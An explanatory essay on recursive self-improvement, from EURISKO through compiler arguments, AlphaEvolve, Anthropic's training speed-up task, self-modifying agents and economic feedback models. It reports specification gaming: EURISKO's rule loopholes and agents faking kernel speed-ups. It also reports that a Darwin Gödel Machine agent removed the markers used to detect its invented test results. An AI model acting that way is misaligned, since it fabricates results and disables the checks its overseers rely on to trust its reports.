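In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began work on Eurisko, a program that could write new rules for its own search. It grew out of AM, which explored mathematics by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided AM's choices. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's eventual limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another field.

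*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program of that name, explains why getting a program to improve its own heuristics was harder than he had expected. A small change to a Lisp program often produced a sensible mathematical idea, because Lisp and mathematics are closely related, but the same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat therefore designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions, so that small changes usually produced a different but meaningful rule.

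*Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) describes a program meant to generate its own heuristics, ways of representing knowledge and control procedures for each new field. It partly succeeded. EURISKO's heuristics could modify other heuristics, and the program invented new kinds of labelled parts for heuristics. It also stored its main control loop, which chose what to work on next, in a form it could rewrite. But according to Lenat, rewriting the loop "has always resulted in bugs", partly because the program didn't know enough about programming.

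EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the war game Traveller. The rules ran to more than 100 pages and gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and gave the program a fleet of 20 large ships to start from. EURISKO simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and turned the differences into rules for the next design. Its final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody involved in designing it had played the game before.

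Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Agents that make a kernel look faster by reusing old results exploit gaps in the rules in much the same way.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a different fleet. The year before, it had discovered a heuristic that the best choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. This rule helped it quickly design a ship that was key to the new fleet. This is a small example of strong self-modification, because a rule the program had found made its later search more effective.

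Lenat's help makes the result harder to interpret. By 1983 EURISKO had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy classes such teams of people and programs as indirect recursive improvement, and says we can't really call it self-improvement as long as the people stay the same.

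EURISKO also worked in other fields. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, report three experiments on three-dimensional electronic devices, which led to some novel designs and design rules. Mathematics was less rewarding: in about 500 hours, EURISKO considered 1,000 new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function if the program was going to need it even once. EURISKO had learned this from multiplication, which was quick, and factorisation, which was slow. Lenat says the program would have run better if it had started with this rule.

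These totals don't show whether the 11 heuristics made the next 11 easier to find, which is what *g* would measure. EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had explored these fields so thoroughly that a program relying on simple generalisation and analogy would find little new.

He also noticed that testing a rule takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept. To judge a rule, the program might have to use it to create a dozen concepts and then test those. The same problem affects any system that modifies its own search method, because judging a change means running the search again.

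Lenat moved on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of everyday knowledge. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that Lenat started Cyc because of his own theory of why EURISKO had stalled. But Lenat thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it in Traveller, where human players copied real naval tactics and missed the loopholes.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) wrote that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise, but that few AI researchers went back to explain a program's problems as Lenat had. Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. EURISKO has much the same problem. Most of the evidence comes from Lenat, who built it and pruned its rules, and nobody compared it with a version left to run alone. EURISKO shows that a program can invent useful rules for itself and still stall,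 but it doesn't show that every such program must stall.

### Insight or many small steps

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled because it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a huge search. Its changes were either blind or followed simple rules. He considered EURISKO more recursive than human beings or natural selection because it could modify the rules that modified its rules. He concluded from its failure that a program needs more than access to its own code to keep improving.

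Tim Tyler, a programmer who had written about self-improving compilers earlier in 2008, objected that Yudkowsky was treating insight as something a system either has or lacks. Tyler had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganise a program's code without changing what it does. In his experience, these tools had improved through thousands or even millions of small additions over several decades, with no sudden jumps. The reply was that people had written all those additions, and that the process could look very different if machines wrote them faster than people.

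Tyler's account of how tools have improved has held up, and so has the reply's point about who improves them. Language-model agents can now write some of the additions, such as new rules for LLVM, though these rules are often too narrow. The agents' skill, as measured by GSO, has also increased in stages, mostly because of new models rather than rules the agents had written for themselves.

It is more useful to judge a system's insight by how many attempts it needs to find a good change than by whether it stalls. If stalling is the only evidence that a program lacks insight, then the lack of insight explains little about why it stalled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked out what a bit-counting loop was for and replaced it with a formula, a program that an exhaustive search would have had almost no chance of finding. By this measure, language models have some of the insight that EURISKO lacked.

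### Gains of 20% and 3%

Yampolskiy expects an optimiser applied to its own code to converge quickly. He writes that a supercompiler might become 20% more efficient the first time it optimises its own source code and 3% the second, and would stop improving after a few more rounds. These figures are hypothetical. He introduces them with "perhaps" and names no program or experiment, and fully self-applicable supercompilers were not available to test.

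His source is Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a critique of Chalmers's argument for superintelligence. Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the outside world, so a closed system can't develop it. The paper is a philosophical argument about minds rather than a study of compilers, and the two percentages are best read as an illustration.

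They are close to Yudkowsky's invented example, in which the step from 1.2 to 1.24 is a gain of 3.3%. But that example only works if the optimiser's search has a time limit. Otherwise, compiling the same source code again gains nothing.

A second gain is possible if the optimiser works on its own output instead of its source code, since one pass can create opportunities for another. That gain has nothing to do with self-improvement, because any program might become slightly faster after a second pass through the same optimiser.

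Yampolskiy also argues for convergence on the general ground that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region they can't leave. The linear rule is a counterexample when *g* is 1 or more. Physical limits would eventually stop any real system, but we can't tell from them whether it would stop after a gain of 25% or after a factor of a million. The specialisers in the Futamura projections do reach a fixed point, but for the more specific reason that each step reproduces the same function.

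### Individuals and communities

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang also drew on compilers when he argued against an intelligence explosion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", published in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. According to its subtitle, as given in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), the singularity "will probably never come". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes the essay as a close examination of the idea that programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of his arguments, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement occurs in human civilisation as a whole but not in individuals.

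*Compiler Quest* compares building a self-hosting compiler to a role-playing game. The programmer starts with a compiler that can do little more than build itself, and uses it to compile a version with a few more features. Those features make the next ones easier to write. Each version helps to produce a better successor, but a person supplies the improvements in every round.

J. Storrs Hall starts from similar evidence but reaches a more optimistic conclusion. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", the sceptics' name for the belief that a machine could go on learning and improving itself indefinitely. Hall accepts that the experiments up to then supported the sceptics. AM and EURISKO had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but both had stopped making progress. Genetic programming, which evolves programs through random variation and selection,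 had reached a similar limit.

One explanation is that every learner needs a bias, a tendency to try some ideas before others. A strong bias makes learning faster but narrower, so a fast learner is likely to get stuck. Hall replies that a community can contain learners with different biases. An individual scientist may never give up a mistaken theory, but others try different ones, and he sees no upper limit on what science as a whole can learn. A community of machines with human-level intelligence could do the same. He adds that evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by analogy with AM it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it did not.

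Chiang and Hall therefore agree about where lasting improvement has happened, but disagree about whether machines could continue it themselves. The failures of AM and EURISKO don't settle this because, as Hall points out, science has kept improving even though individual scientists get stuck. His argument doesn't show that science can improve without limit, or how fast progress would be.

Hall expected self-improvement to be slow. He thought it would take a community of AI systems, each at the level of a research scientist, whose software would take years to write and debug. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was poorly developed. Language models have overturned that part of his reasoning, since programming is now among the things they do best.

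He also separates speed from the ability to learn. A human-level AI running 1,000 times faster than a person could read a book in a second, but it might still be unable to learn anything a person couldn't eventually learn. The extra speed adds little to an exhaustive search over programs, but it could save decades of work for a researcher whose experiments run entirely on a computer.

### When the optimiser can invent optimisations

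Yudkowsky's argument holds for a compiler with a fixed set of rules. Suppose instead that an optimiser can invent a rule and add it to its own source code. The first step of the argument still holds because the optimiser must preserve what other programs compute, and the second still holds because the optimiser is still a program.

The third step fails because the new version produces different machine code for some inputs, as any compiler does after its developers add an optimisation. The fourth step then fails too, because the new version may improve its own source code in ways the old one couldn't. This makes further rounds possible but doesn't determine how much each one gains. The full-employment theorem guarantees that some improvement always remains, but it may be tiny or take a million years to find.

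The returns from self-improvement depend on whether new rules help the optimiser find more rules. Suppose an agent takes an hour to invent a rule, spending 57 minutes waiting for a language model and 3 minutes compiling. A rule that makes the compiler twice as fast shortens the next round by 1.5 minutes, or 2.5%. Even an infinitely fast compiler would save only 5%, by Amdahl's law.

*AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) points out that compilers are faster and cheaper to run than language models. It suggests using models to discover optimisations, possibly with proofs, and leaving compilers to apply them. This division of labour is sensible because the model has to find each rule only once. But adding rules to the compiler does not change the model that found them. Yudkowsky calls this non-recursive optimisation, in which one part of a system improves another.

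An optimiser that invents rules also has to judge them. As with a new optimisation in CakeML, a proof can show that a rule is correct but not that it is worth having. For that, the optimiser has to time a range of compiled programs, and if the range is badly chosen, it will favour rules that don't help other programs. Lenat removed EURISKO's bad heuristics himself. Without him, EURISKO would have needed a reliable test of its own, and its success with the Traveller rules suggests that it would have searched for loopholes in that test too.

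## AI systems rewriting the software they are trained and run on

How much an AI system can improve itself by rewriting software depends on which of its parts it can rewrite and what each part contributes.

### What there is to rewrite

A language model is a neural network, which mostly multiplies large matrices. The numbers in those matrices, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Training sets them by having the network predict the next piece of a text, measuring the error and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The code for this can be short. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights, but Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote a program of about 1,000 lines of C that trains it.

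| Part | What a rewrite can change | How developers can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | What the model knows and can do | Benchmarks and other tests |
| Training code | The speed of training and what the model learns | Equal output for pure speed-ups, otherwise tests of the trained model |
| GPU kernels and compilers | The speed of training and use | Comparison with the old version, sometimes a proof |
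| Agent scaffold | How the model uses tools, plans and checks its work | Success on a set of tasks |

Behaviour-preserving rewriting works best on kernels, compilers and the parts of the training code that only move data around. It can do almost nothing with the weights. Even if a specialiser treated them as known inputs, as it treats the source program in the first Futamura projection, the residual program would do about the same arithmetic, because nearly every multiplication also depends on the user's text, which is unknown.

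### The utilisation ceiling

The hardware limits how much faster the same computation can run. Suppose a training run needs *N* arithmetic operations and the processors can perform at most *P* a second. If the program keeps them busy at a fraction *u* of that peak, the run takes

*N* / (*u* × *P*) seconds

A rewritten program that performs the same operations on the same processors takes at least *N*/*P* seconds, so the largest possible speed-up is 1/*u*. For example, a program running at 40% of peak can be made at most 2.5 times faster this way.

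The fraction *u* is called utilisation. Meta reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, which leaves room for a speed-up of 2.3 to 2.6 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a single kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Google had reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and ByteDance reached 55% in a 2024 test on 12,288 GPUs. Few laboratories publish the figure for their newest models. Real programs can't reach 100%, because processors have to exchange data and wait for memory.

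When a model writes text for one user, the rate at which the GPU reads memory limits its speed. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU must read all the model's weights for each one. For a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, that is 16 GB per token. Nvidia's H100 GPU reads about 3.35 TB a second, so the reading takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 0.016 milliseconds. Faster arithmetic therefore can't help, but serving many users at once raises total output because they share each reading of the weights.

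To get past these ceilings, developers have to change the computation. They can use less precise numbers. The H100 does arithmetic on 8-bit numbers twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, but it rounds the results more coarsely, so the trained model comes out slightly different. Developers can also use a better algorithm, which sometimes preserves the output. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it would have produced itself. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported speed-ups of two to three times with identical outputs.

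The largest gains have come from changing how models learn. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is far more than the factor of 2.5 from better utilisation. But a new training method produces a different network, so these gains don't come from behaviour-preserving rewriting.

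### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary system mentioned earlier, has rewritten part of the software that trains its own underlying model. A person first gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). AlphaEvolve then selects earlier programs from a database and prompts Google's Gemini models to change them. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one fewer, better ones. The evaluator runs the new programs, and the best go into the database for later rounds.

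Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own time. Since that saving was 1% of the total, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, which is also the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

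AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, although compilers had already optimised the code heavily. It found a new scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit for a future TPU, Google's own AI processor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the simplified circuit as functionally equivalent to the original.

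All these figures are Google's own. Gemini helped to shorten Gemini's training, which is a real feedback loop but a weak one. A 1% saving ends a 100-day training run one day sooner and doesn't make the resulting model any better at finding the next saving. Google DeepMind also says that kernel work that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments. That could matter more than the 1% saving, because it speeds up the search for improvements.

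A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system found better cache-management rules in two days, work that had previously taken people months. It also suggested compiler strategies that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality, so the changes can't all have preserved behaviour. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

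The evaluator also needs close attention. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. Starting from a simple design, AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between that design and the best possible one. In the typical workflow the paper describes, however, people set up the task, ran a small trial, worked out why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores being optimised, and tried again.

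### Slow starting code and fast starting code

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic report, gives an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

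The starting program must have been very inefficient. For Mythos Preview to make it 52 times faster, the original must have either run at less than 2% of the machine's peak speed or done more arithmetic than necessary. Anthropic says in a footnote that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". Comparing the models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

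Results differ for well-tuned code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a set level of prediction error on eight H100 GPUs. According to *Recursive self-improvement*, on metacriticcapital, an investor's blog that quotes a forum post, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, then stayed near 3 until July. The changes included a new method of updating the weights, 8-bit arithmetic in the last layer and extra connections between layers. Most of these changes produce a different network, which the rules allow as long as it predicts text well enough.

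METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has used the speedrun to compare the cost of progress by people and by agents. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. METR calls the estimate very uncertain.

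METR then gave six AI models the record program from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000, but the models made only small contributions. This result is compatible with Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up, because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. A better robot reaches higher branches, so a new model can bring a burst of progress that then runs out.

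### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

An agent's scaffold is ordinary code, so the agent can edit it. In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer around a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model to try to improve the code in several ways, and returns the highest-scoring version. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it did on other programming tasks.

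With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over a few rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. Some of the GPT-4 improvers reinvented known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the best candidates. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights and the scoring stayed fixed. The experiments ran for too few rounds to show where the gains would have levelled off.

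The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks agents from the archive, has them modify their own code and tests the results on programming problems. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose among them.

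The system could not change its language model, the tests or the rules for choosing agents from the archive. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications, and the results were worse. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, which would be strong self-modification. But the runs were too expensive to repeat many times, and half the bugs remained unfixed. When asked to stop inventing results for tests it had never run, one agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

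New weights have raised the score much further. Anthropic says that in two years models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to about as high as the benchmark can measure. A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, but once it does that well, the fixed model's ability limits the score.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, changes how the system chooses which agents to develop further. Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's test score did not reliably predict how good its descendants would be, so they judged each agent by the descendants it had already produced. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues presented Hyperagents, which combine the code that solves tasks and the code that modifies the agent in a single program, so the agent can rewrite its own method of making changes. The language model remains fixed here too, so these gains also depend on what that model can do.

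### What the laboratories measure

AI companies now have much larger feedback loops, in which people use models to help build the next ones. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

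In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its code reviewers have become a bottleneck because engineers now submit more code.

Deciding what to do next is harder for a model than writing code. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

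In a separate experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

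OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart from its September report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, guesses that the sharp rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up their research.

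All of these figures come from companies that sell the models. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article on the reaction to Anthropic's report (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the report as well as sincere belief. But Anthropic has also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. This is compatible with the poll. If, for example, half of a project's time goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments, making the people four times faster speeds up the project by only 1/(0.5 + 0.125), or 1.6 times.

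### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimated in September 2026 whether this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three links:

1. A more capable model raises research effort, by making researchers more productive or doing research itself.
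2. More effort makes training more efficient. In the past, effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually gives 1% more efficiency.
3. More efficient training produces a more capable model. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

Suppose one extra point on the index raises research effort by 15%. Training then becomes about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point. That point raises research effort again, so 15% is the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. If a point raises effort by less than that, each round adds less than the one before.

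To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They took the fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's poll and assumed there was no clear gain at the start. Fourfold growth over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. On these figures, one extra point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of about 2.3. This is the same sum as for the compiler with a one-hour search, with *g* at 0.56.

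The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Staff may have overestimated their own gains, and their labour is only part of research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. But an average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point has become more valuable, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a METR note (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

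The model also allows for temporary spurts of progress. If training has two necessary parts and AI can speed up only one, progress accelerates for a while, then slows as the other part takes up most of the time, as in Amdahl's law. Kernel optimisation is likely to follow this pattern, because kernels are easy to test but have limited room for improvement. New network designs may allow larger gains, but testing them takes a lot of compute.

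A shortage of computing power could also hold progress back. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in training helped mainly at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, a better algorithm might bring little benefit. Experiments use a lot of computing power too. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to final training runs. More AI researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same processors.

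*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. It points out that fast progress alone doesn't show that this number is above 1, since progress can also be rapid for other reasons, for instance because companies are spending more. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

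### Seed AI and trained networks

Much of the older writing on an intelligence explosion assumed a seed AI, a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it. Critics doubt that this reasoning applies to trained networks. A seed AI could find a poor memory algorithm in its code and replace it. A language model has no such code to replace, because its methods were learned in training and are spread across billions of weights. Researchers can change some individual facts in a network, but they can't yet isolate its method of reasoning and replace it with a better one.

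Improvement is also slower and more expensive when it depends on training. A compiler can rebuild itself in minutes, but a new frontier model takes months and a great deal of computing power to develop. If each generation costs more than the last for the same gain, self-improvement may never become explosive.

An AI system can improve its successor without understanding its own weights. People have built ever better networks without being able to read them, by changing the training code, the data and the network's design, then measuring the results. An AI system can do the same work. It can also retrain an existing model on new data, which costs far less than training one from scratch, or rewrite the scaffold in an afternoon.

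This argument seems right about what is possible, but experiments will have to show how fast it can happen. Researchers disagree about how much of the work AI can take over. Jeff Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that solutions exist for all the obstacles and only need refining. He gave self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. Clune has a commercial interest because he co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build it.

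Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI, was more doubtful. He told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that models are not good enough at judging their own results. If a system can't tell whether its new version is better, he argued, the process may stop after the first round. This problem doesn't arise with kernels, because they can be tested in seconds. Testing a new training method may require another training run, and the result is only as reliable as the benchmarks used to judge the model.
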